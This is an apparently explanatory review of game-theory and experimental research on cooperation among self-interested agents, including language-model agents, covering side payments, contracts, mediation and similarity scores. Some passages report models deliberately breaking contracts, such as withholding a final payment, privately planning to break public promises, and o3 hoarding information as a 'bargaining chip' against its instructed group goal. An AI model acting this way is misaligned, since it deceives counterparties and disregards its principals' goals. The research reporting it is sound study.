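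Promises can also lead to a worse outcome in a game that already has a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. The best total is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. Swerving is now too expensive for the first driver, so the second has to swerve instead. The first driver gains 1 and never pays the 20, but the total falls to 2.

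Jackson and Wilkie find that promises lead to the best total payoff in some games, including some versions of the overuse of a shared resource. For other games, they expect people to develop institutions such as limits on the promises players can make, or third parties that settle disputes. Some earlier studies of donors who offer to match each other's contributions reached more optimistic results, but they allowed only certain kinds of promise. Someone designing a payment system for AI agents could impose similar limits, provided the agents can't make promises outside the system.

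### Commitments in small steps

Geffner and colleagues keep the promises one-sided but limit their size in each round. Every agent can add to what it will pay for each outcome, up to a small cap, by promising the money to another agent or promising to destroy it. All the agents see the new promises and then vote on whether to hold another round. If any agent votes no, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

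Their main theorem starts from any game with a finite number of players and actions and any *non-degenerate* equilibrium of that game. Let uᵢ be what agent i gets in that equilibrium, and W the highest total payoff that the agents can achieve. Choose any division of W that leaves every agent strictly better off than in the equilibrium:

> x₁ + … + xₙ = W, with xᵢ > uᵢ for every agent i

For some small enough cap, there is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole process in which each agent gets exactly xᵢ.

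The public-goods game shows why small steps help. Suppose the cap is 0.25, and in each round each agent promises to destroy another 0.25 of its own payoff if it alone fails to contribute. After nine rounds, an agent that lets the other contribute alone gets 1.75 instead of 4. Contributing is then the best response to an agent that contributes, so both can stop making promises, contribute, and get 2 each. If either agent departs from this plan before then, the other ends the process and neither contributes.

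With unlimited promises, an agent could defeat this threat by offering slightly more than 1 at once, which would persuade the other to contribute alone. A single step of 0.25 is too small to do this, so mutual refusal is still an equilibrium after any one deviation, and the agent that deviated gets 0 instead of 2. The threat also depends on the money being destroyed. If the agents promised it to each other, the payment to a lone contributor would eventually exceed 1, and mutual refusal would no longer be a credible threat.

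Small steps can also protect an agent that depends on being paid. In another of the researchers' games, two agents get nothing if both choose A and −2 each if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. With a single promise, the first agent would need to offer only about 1 to make B the second agent's best response to B, and the second would end up with about −2. In the step-by-step process, the first agent can promise 1 in each of six rounds, so that it ends up with 4 and the second with 3. If the first agent stops early, the second chooses A and both get nothing.

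The starting equilibrium must be non-degenerate so that it survives small changes to the payoffs. In particular, every action an agent doesn't use must be strictly worse for it than the ones it does use. If an unused action ties with one the agent uses, a tiny promised payment may break the tie and destroy the equilibrium that the agents were relying on as a threat. Most equilibria are non-degenerate.

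The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but the process has others, so agents might not reach the good one. They might also disagree about how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split, and point out that any agent can limit its losses by ending the process after the first round. The agents also have to know each other's payoffs, which agents built by rival firms might not. The proof gives no practical estimate of how small the cap must be, and halving the cap doubles the bound on the number of rounds.

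### From a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt

An outsider who wants the agents to cooperate can pay them directly. In the example dilemma, it might promise each agent 1.1 if both cooperate:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 4.1, 4.1 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium and the best outcome for both agents. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. The payment has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where neither agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but they still have to coordinate on cooperating.

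That problem can be severe. An agent that expects the other to cooperate with probability *p* gets 4.1*p* on average from cooperating and 1 + 3*p* from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. This threshold falls between those of the two riskier Stag Hunts that Wang and colleagues tested, where agents without gifts learned to hunt together in 8.6% of runs in one game and in none in the other. The payoffs differ, so the rates needn't carry over, but an outsider could easily offer this bonus and see no cooperation. In general, a bonus of *b* works only if each agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability above 1/*b*, so even a bonus of 2 each requires a probability above one half.

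Talking might not help much either. An agent that plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, since it then gets 4 instead of 1. An agent would therefore promise to cooperate whatever it planned to do.

The outsider can avoid the problem by promising 1.1 to any agent that cooperates, whatever the other does:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 4.1, 4.1 | 1.1, 4 |
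| **First agent defects** | 4, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the dominant action (4.1 beats 4, and 1.1 beats 1), so the agents' expectations of each other no longer matter. Both cooperate, and the outsider pays 2.2, the same amount it would have paid if the first promise had worked. The extra promise to a lone cooperator costs nothing, because neither agent cooperates alone.

In *K-Implementation* (2011), Monderer and Tennenholtz study how little an outsider can pay to get players to choose from a particular set of outcomes. The outsider promises payments that depend on what the players do, and it succeeds if rational players, who avoid dominated actions, then choose only from that set. If it never has to pay more than *k* when they do so, the promise is a *k*-implementation. The outsider can't fine players or remove any of their options. It only needs to observe what they do and be trusted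 to pay.

The outsider has to pay at least 2 in total to get mutual cooperation in the example dilemma. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the outsider can't reduce that, so it has to raise each cooperator's payoff from 3 to at least 4. In a Stag Hunt, the outsider may not have to pay anything. In the version described earlier, two cooperators get 4 each, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3. The outsider only has to promise slightly more than 1 to an agent that cooperates alone, and it never has to pay this because both agents cooperate. An outsider that knows why the agents defect can therefore save money. It has to pay agents that are tempted to defect, but the promise may be enough if they defect only because they distrust each other.

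Independent learners may not settle on the equilibrium the payer prefers, even if it is the best one for them, so *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* looks for payments that make cooperation a dominant strategy. It trains a payer in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid. Each agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the total is higher if each leaves the other's coins alone. The payer learns which action to recommend to each agent and the smallest payment that makes following the recommendation best, whatever the other agent does.

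The agents matched the highest total reward that fully cooperative agents achieved, and the payer spent just over 30% of that total. The researchers then fixed the payment scheme and trained new agents from scratch, each learning alone. These agents followed the recommendations 80–90% of the time and earned about as much. A simpler scheme that spent the same amount by paying agents a constant fraction of the total reward did much worse, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the learned scheme also needed small extra payments to keep the agents from deviating.

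The payer in this experiment had a strong reason to pay, because the researchers rewarded it for the agents' success and gave each unit the agents earned ten times the weight of a unit the payer spent. In the example dilemma, the payer spends 2.2 to raise the agents' own total from 2 to 6, so an outsider would pay only if it valued those 4 extra units at more than 2.2.

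## Language-model agents that write their own contracts

Most of the agents described so far learned by trial and error over many games, and researchers usually decided what the agents could pay each other for. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and propose terms straight away. In one negotiation from an early Minecraft experiment by Yocum and colleagues, an agent called Glitch proposed a contract that would leave it with 41 emeralds and its partner with 37. The partner accepted because Glitch would do the extra work of mining diamonds.

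In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts with three other ways of getting self-interested language models to cooperate. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own total points, and left out the games' names so that it couldn't recall a well-known strategy. Every combination of models played each game three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

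The models played four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.
- In the public goods game, three agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose different prices, both receive the lower one, but the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
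- In the Trust Game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with a second agent, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

### Four mechanisms and what they change

With *repetition*, the same agents play again and again. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so they play five rounds on average. Suppose each agent in the example dilemma cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. An agent that always cooperates can expect 15 points. One that defects from the start gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 8.

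With *reputation*, agents change partners every round but can see how their new partner has recently behaved. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the new partner's previous partners, which can help them judge whether a past defection was a justified response to another agent's defection.

With *mediation*, agents can let a third party, the mediator, act for them according to a plan they know in advance. In the example dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone:

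| | Second agent delegates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent delegates** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **First agent defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. (The agents can also cooperate without the mediator, but delegating always earns them more.)

With a *contract*, agents attach a payment to each action, such as a fine for defecting.

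The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each agent made one proposal, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. A program selected the proposal with the most votes and broke ties at random. A contract took effect only if every agent then signed it, whereas each agent could decide for itself whether to use the mediator.

Only contracts change the game's payoffs. Under the other three mechanisms, a lone defector still gets 4 in the example dilemma, but it may not find a partner that cooperates. These mechanisms change which strategies do best, because other agents or the mediator can respond to what an agent does, so they can help agents that have nothing to pay each other with. Contracts can achieve outcomes that the original game doesn't offer, such as compensating an agent that would otherwise lose by cooperating.

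### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among rational agents. Take any equilibrium e of a game that agents play once, and any combination of actions a that every agent prefers to it. Let uᵢ be agent i's payoff, so that:

> uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(e) for every agent i

The game with the mechanism added then has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent gets uᵢ(a). Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. If agents see only a few past rounds, as in the experiments, the researchers' result for these two mechanisms covers only ordinary equilibria, which may depend on empty threats.

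The proof for contracts describes a plan that no agent can gain by departing from. Every agent proposes a contract under which the others pay a large sum to anyone who cooperates. The agents vote only for this contract, sign it, and cooperate. If any other contract wins the vote, they refuse to sign it and defect. When everyone cooperates, the payments cancel out, and each agent gets its payoff from mutual cooperation.

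However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. An agent gains nothing by signing a contract if it expects another agent to refuse, or by using the mediator if it expects nobody else to delegate. (The theorem about contracts between learning agents avoids this problem by assuming that one agent proposes the contract and each of the others votes as if its vote were decisive.) In theory, the four mechanisms are equally capable of supporting cooperation, so a designer can't use the theory to predict which one will work best in practice.

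### How much the models cooperated

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time.

The table shows the models' average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated fully.

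| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
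| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, but nearly all their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms were within 0.05 of each other, and repetition beat both in the Trust Game.

The researchers attribute the gap between contracts and mediation to GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate. This probably lowered results most in the public goods game, where a typical mediator contributes only if all three agents delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were easier to use because the models usually signed the winning contract, and the best action was then fairly obvious.

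Reputation did surprisingly badly. Models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Seeing the records of a partner's previous partners made the results worse, although the theorem relies on this information to distinguish justified defections from selfish ones. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, models tended to cooperate more under reputation when another round was less likely, even though they then had less to gain from a good record. The researchers suspect that the models handle long histories poorly, but this wouldn't explain why a lower chance of future rounds increased cooperation.

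The models mostly explained their decisions by citing their own payoffs and what rational players would do. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acted, but defection was nearly universal without a mechanism, which also suggests that the models weren't cooperating out of generosity when they had one.

### What happens when users switch models

These averages give each model equal weight. In practice, users would probably abandon models that earned them less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that do well become more common. Each model began with an equal share of the population, and its share then changed over 1,000 steps:

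> new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff against the current population)

Without a mechanism, this lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. Models that cooperate lose to those that defect, so GPT-4o disappeared and left the others with nobody to exploit. With the mechanisms, payoffs rose to almost the level of full cooperation: from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation, and from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts. (The researchers couldn't apply the method to reputation.)

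The mechanisms reversed the effect because models that used them badly now earned less. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o earned an average of 0.24, while the two versions of Gemini earned about 0.86. As GPT-4o became rarer, the remaining models more often met partners that delegated, so they cooperated more.

A model's initial score can therefore be a poor predictor of its later score. In one example of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

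The simulation changed how common each model was, but not how any model behaved. It therefore shows that these six models would not have undermined the mechanisms by competing for users. The researchers did not test what would happen if a developer built a new model specifically to exploit the mechanisms, and they leave that to future work.

### What the models proposed and signed

Most of the models' proposals could support cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Cooperation was at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did, under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

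The Trust Game was harder. Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50–67% for the other models. One likely reason is that the game requires larger payments. In the public goods game, a contributor loses 1 point and gets back half, so a fine of 1 for not contributing is more than enough. In the Trust Game, the second agent gets 20 by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them, so any fine for keeping them and reward for sharing them must add up to at least 10.

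A group needs only one good proposal, as long as the agents recognise it. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70–90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. Once a contract had won the vote, all the agents signed it even more often.

But signing a contract can leave an agent worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged only 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent gets when everyone does. The groups came close to full cooperation, so much of Claude's loss probably came from payments it had agreed to make. A rational agent would have refused any contract it expected to leave it worse off. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts and say that this usually mattered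 less once defectors became rare. Claude's results varied widely across the three repetitions, so its average is uncertain.

Their contracts also had no stated limit on payments. One sample contract in the paper pays 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. In a game where the original payoffs are only a few points, a model that misjudged such a contract could lose far more than it could without one. A cap on payments would limit these losses, though it would have to be high enough for games like the Trust Game.

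Contracts were also the least effective mechanism in a Stag Hunt, which the researchers added for comparison. The average payoff was 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with reputation. Agents that always cooperated got 5.

GPT-4o and Qwen account for most of this gap. Both averaged about 3.5 with contracts, about the same as without a mechanism, but about 4.4 or more with each of the other mechanisms. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Repetition and reputation also directly help agents predict each other, which is the only problem they face in a Stag Hunt. A designer should therefore find out why agents fail to cooperate before giving them contracts.

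### When nobody enforces the contract

CoopEval's games are much simpler than most real agreements. The models knew every payoff, had at most four basic actions, and could write a contract that covered all of them. A program then made every payment. Each combination of models also played only three times per game, so CoopEval relies on averages across many combinations rather than on individual matches.

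Guaranteed enforcement may matter most. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied newer models that could break their agreements. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated catering contracts in ordinary language, with one model as the customer and another as the supplier. They reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal, and the models struggled most when ingredient prices and deliveries were unpredictable.

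The researchers then tested whether the models would keep to a separate set of contracts. Each contract lasted 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. The other party was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did. The models still broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as the customer. It typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment, when the supplier could no longer respond. This earned it an average of 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that kept the contract.

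The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so inability to meet the terms wasn't the main problem. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, done with the help of another language model, classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to 3–13% of games. With these instructions, the models also earned less, and as suppliers they did considerably worse than the program that kept its contracts. Their owners might therefore be tempted to leave the instructions out.

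An unenforced contract doesn't change the payoffs, so it amounts to a promise. In *CoopEval*'s terms, defection is still the dominant action however sincerely the agents discuss the game beforehand. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading models readily broke public promises when they could gain by it, although the researchers had chosen the promises for them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a private plan, then a public announcement and finally an action. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned to break over 90% of the announcements they later broke. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others didn't, so payoffs were unequal from the first round onwards.

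Escrow would stop a customer from withholding the last payment if the customer doesn't have to approve its release. Ciliberto and colleagues' proposed design meets this condition, but only for work that a computer can check.

### Code, ordinary language and points

The form of a contract can matter even when a program enforces it. Wyse and colleagues tested this with a board game in which two copies of the same model each try to reach a goal. Moving onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help, and they can promise to use their chips for each other's moves. Without contracts, the six models tested broke about a third of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

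Some contracts listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program carried them out automatically. These raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The researchers also tested contracts written in ordinary language, with another model deciding whether the agreement covered each move. On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the contracts carried out by a program, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contracts.

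The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, so the models hadn't simply negotiated worse terms. Neither kind was usually enough to get both players to the goal, so they had to make further deals during the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many of these deals. When they declined one, they nearly always cited the contract, even though it didn't cover everything they needed. An agreement can therefore do harm by making agents think they have fully solved a problem they have only partly solved.

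In a third version, the players agreed to transfer points when one of them reached the goal. These contracts were often lopsided. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of cases had just one player receiving any payment. Contracts about squares were more balanced, and on these boards they raised the weaker player's score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's. The models accepted contracts 86% of the time overall, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the terms are fair or sufficient.

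### Contracts in a busier market

The ranking of mechanisms can also change when agents have other reasons to behave well. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market with 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. It could also cheat by accepting another agent's goods and delivering nothing in return. Over 200 rounds, the researchers gradually added 16 simple programs that always cheated.

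| Mechanism | Average total for honest agents | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | 8,330 |
| None | 1,209 | 12,563 |
| Contracts | 1,130 | 2,717 |

Contracts did worse than no mechanism, even in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived. Agents rejected or ignored 1,448 of the 4,817 contracts proposed, and breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due, despite a fine of 6 points. In contrast, an agent could use the mediator with a single action and no fee, and if both sides of a trade used it, neither could cheat.

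Agents in this market traded repeatedly with the same neighbours, remembered who had cheated them and could warn everyone else, so they already had some of the benefits of repetition and reputation without a formal mechanism. Honest agents therefore had less to gain from contracts than in *CoopEval*'s one-off games, and negotiating contracts took extra steps. The simulation ran only once for each mechanism and used a single model, so it is weak evidence that mediation is generally better. But it is a reason to compare contracts with whatever agents already use to keep each other honest, as well as with a game in which they have no way to do so.

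## Giving language models a common goal or a common origin

Agents need contracts only when they have different goals. A company that runs every agent on a project can more simply instruct them all to pursue the same goal. Even when agents work for different companies, many of them run on the same language model. A shared goal or a shared model can lead to cooperation, but neither guarantees that the agents' interests agree.

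### A shared goal when helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested a shared instruction under conditions that make cooperation about as easy as possible. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, work together for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, initially divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of the pieces. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and they keep the pieces they send. An agent earns $10,000 for each completed task it submits.

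The instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. An agent that followed them would send whatever the others requested. Even an agent that cared only about its own revenue would lose nothing by sending it.

A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and immediately submits every completed task finishes about 204 tasks. The researchers ran each of eight models five times and compared the results with this program's. To find out why some models did badly, they automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asked for every missing piece for the agents, so a low score suggests the agents were unwilling to send information. With automatic answers, the system fulfilled every request truthfully, so a low score suggests the agents failed to request the right pieces or submit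 their work. The scores below are percentages of the program's total.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

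OpenAI's o3 was one of the most capable models in the test but had one of the lowest scores. Its score rose to 95% when the system answered o3's requests, so it was clearly able to do the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, did well when the system made the requests but badly when it had to make its own.

The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and the researchers searched these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining might make sense for an agent that wanted only its own revenue and expected others to share information only in exchange for something, but not for one that wanted the group to do well, so o3 apparently hadn't adopted the goal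 in its instructions.

The researchers also class o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but the evidence is much weaker. Without automation, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained the suspicious phrases. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over the requests, although the agents needed the same kind of help as before. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it was able to complete, down from 95%. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted it.

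### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

The researchers then tried three remedies. In the first, they instructed agents to follow a protocol of requesting everything they needed, sending what others requested, and submitting tasks as soon as they could. In the second, they paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent truthfully. In the third, they hid public messages, the other agents' revenues, and each agent's own earlier notes. The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of completed tasks.

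| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | 0% |

Only the bonus changes the agents' payoffs. It gives even a selfish agent a reason to help, and it raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half of what the simple program achieved. The bonus is larger than it looks, since sending the four pieces for one task earns the senders up to $4,000 in total.

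The researchers recommend bonuses for unwilling models and protocols for incompetent ones. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this advice well. It seemed unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did, perhaps because the protocol told agents to send what others requested, which left them less room to refuse. Changing instructions is free, so a company might as well try a protocol first.

Hiding the public list of revenues helped several models, perhaps because they had treated it as a contest. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without the list, which it may have used to coordinate.

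Telling models to maximise the group's total worked almost perfectly in the small games with hidden effort described earlier. In this larger task, some models given the same kind of instruction still bargained with other agents in their group. A developer therefore can't assume that agents will pursue a common goal just because their prompts state one. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

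### Copies with different principals

Suppose a buyer and a seller use the same language model to negotiate for them. The two copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds, but their prompts give them opposed tasks. If they disagree only about the price, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so the copies have nothing to cooperate on, however similar they are.

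Similarity matters more when interests are mixed, as in the example dilemma. Even there, shared weights don't automatically produce cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed 625 copies of Llama 4 on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. They cooperated 29% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people in the same game. (The researchers chose Llama 4 out of nine models because it behaved most like people, so the figure isn't typical of all models.)

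But an agent that knows its partner thinks as it does might reason differently. If both copies are bound to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes of the example dilemma are 3 each and 1 each, and cooperating leads to the better one. The argument also works for agents that are merely similar. Let q_C be the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and q_D the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. The agent can then expect:

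> 3 × q_C from cooperating, and 3 × q_D + 1 from defecting

Cooperating looks better if q_C exceeds q_D by more than one third. For unrelated agents, the two probabilities are equal, and defecting yields 1 more than cooperating. For exact copies, q_C is 1 and q_D is 0, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. The earlier threshold of two thirds is a special case, in which an agent that doesn't match its partner's choice does the opposite.

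This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Cooperating is good news for an agent because it is evidence that the agent's copy is cooperating too.

Causal decision theorists object that an agent should consider only what its action brings about. Nothing the agent does now can change the copy's choice, and defecting earns 1 point more whatever the copy chooses. On this view, cooperating because it is evidence that the copy will cooperate is like avoiding the doctor because people who see doctors tend to be ill. A causal decision theorist can be certain that the copies will choose alike, and so expect 1 point from defecting, and still defect.

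Evidential decision theorists can reply that two copies of a program, unlike two people, may be running the same computation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* suggests that evidential reasoning therefore suits AI agents better than people, but leaves open which theory an ideally rational agent would follow. The payoffs are the same under either theory, so each copy would still prefer to defect against a partner that was certain to cooperate.

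### Cooperation without the philosophical dispute

Principals can avoid this dispute if they choose their agents' strategies in advance and the agents can see how similar those strategies are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a game with the same payoffs as the example dilemma, in which each principal chooses a threshold for its agent. Before acting, each agent sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this sum is no higher than its own threshold.

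If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the difference is zero and both agents always cooperate. If the first principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent defects more, the difference becomes 0.1. The first agent then defects 20% of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2 on average, but the second agent defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.3. The first principal therefore does better to leave its threshold at 1.

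Here the principal's choice causes the other agent to behave differently, so even a causal decision theorist would choose the cooperative threshold. But the agents need a reliable signal that depends on the strategies their principals actually chose. A certificate that both agents run on the same model wouldn't be enough, because one principal could secretly instruct its agent to defect.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Randomly initialised agents trained against each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only when they had first been trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random strategies.

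### What models do with a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested how language models respond when a prompt tells them how similarly they and the other player reason and reach conclusions. The prompt gives this similarity as a percentage and adds that each agent is independently trying to maximise its own points and that both see the same information. The main game was the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*. The researchers asked nine models for ten decisions at each similarity level from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10.

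Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.5) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%, and its reasoning in the examples given followed causal decision theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Some of its answers included the argument that two identical reasoners would both notice that defecting is the dominant action. GPT-4o chose largely at random.

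To explain these results, the researchers treat the score as the probability that the other agent will change its strategy if this one does, which makes it equal to q_C minus q_D. In this game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, so cooperating raises its expected payoff when the score is above 50%. When the researchers raised the benefit to the other agent to 5 or more, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or less. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10–30%. GPT-5.4 mini still always defected.

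The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the group's welfare. This fits a change in their expectations of the other player rather than in their goals.

The theory's predictions were less accurate in *CoopEval*'s public goods game, where each contribution of 1 point returns half a point to each of the three players. Contributing should again raise a player's expected payoff at scores above one half. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. The researchers point out that at a score of 50%, both other players follow only a quarter of the time. That shouldn't matter to an agent that calculates its expected payoff, since even one additional contributor is worth half a point.

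In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, most models already cooperated often without a score, and low scores made them more cautious. In Chicken, models usually swerved more often when they received a score, but Gemma always drove straight when the score was 0%. A completely different driver may do the opposite and swerve, which would make driving straight safe.

### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict what the other agent will do. When told that their score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still responded as if it were meaningful. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. When the prompt gave the score as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Claude defected at every score, although it had mostly cooperated at a similarity of 80%. A principal could exploit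 a competitor's agent by giving it a fake score and instructing its own agent to defect.

Genuine similarity scores gave mixed results, and whether models cooperated depended largely on which test the scores came from. The researchers compared five models' answers to existing tests and told the models the resulting scores before they played the Prisoner's Dilemma. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered 71–73% of the possible gains from cooperation. With scores from a very difficult exam, they recovered only 2%, because their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

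The researchers rank the better scores just above mediation among the mechanisms tested in *CoopEval*. But those scores come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the figure for mediation is an average over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, mediation recovered 83%.

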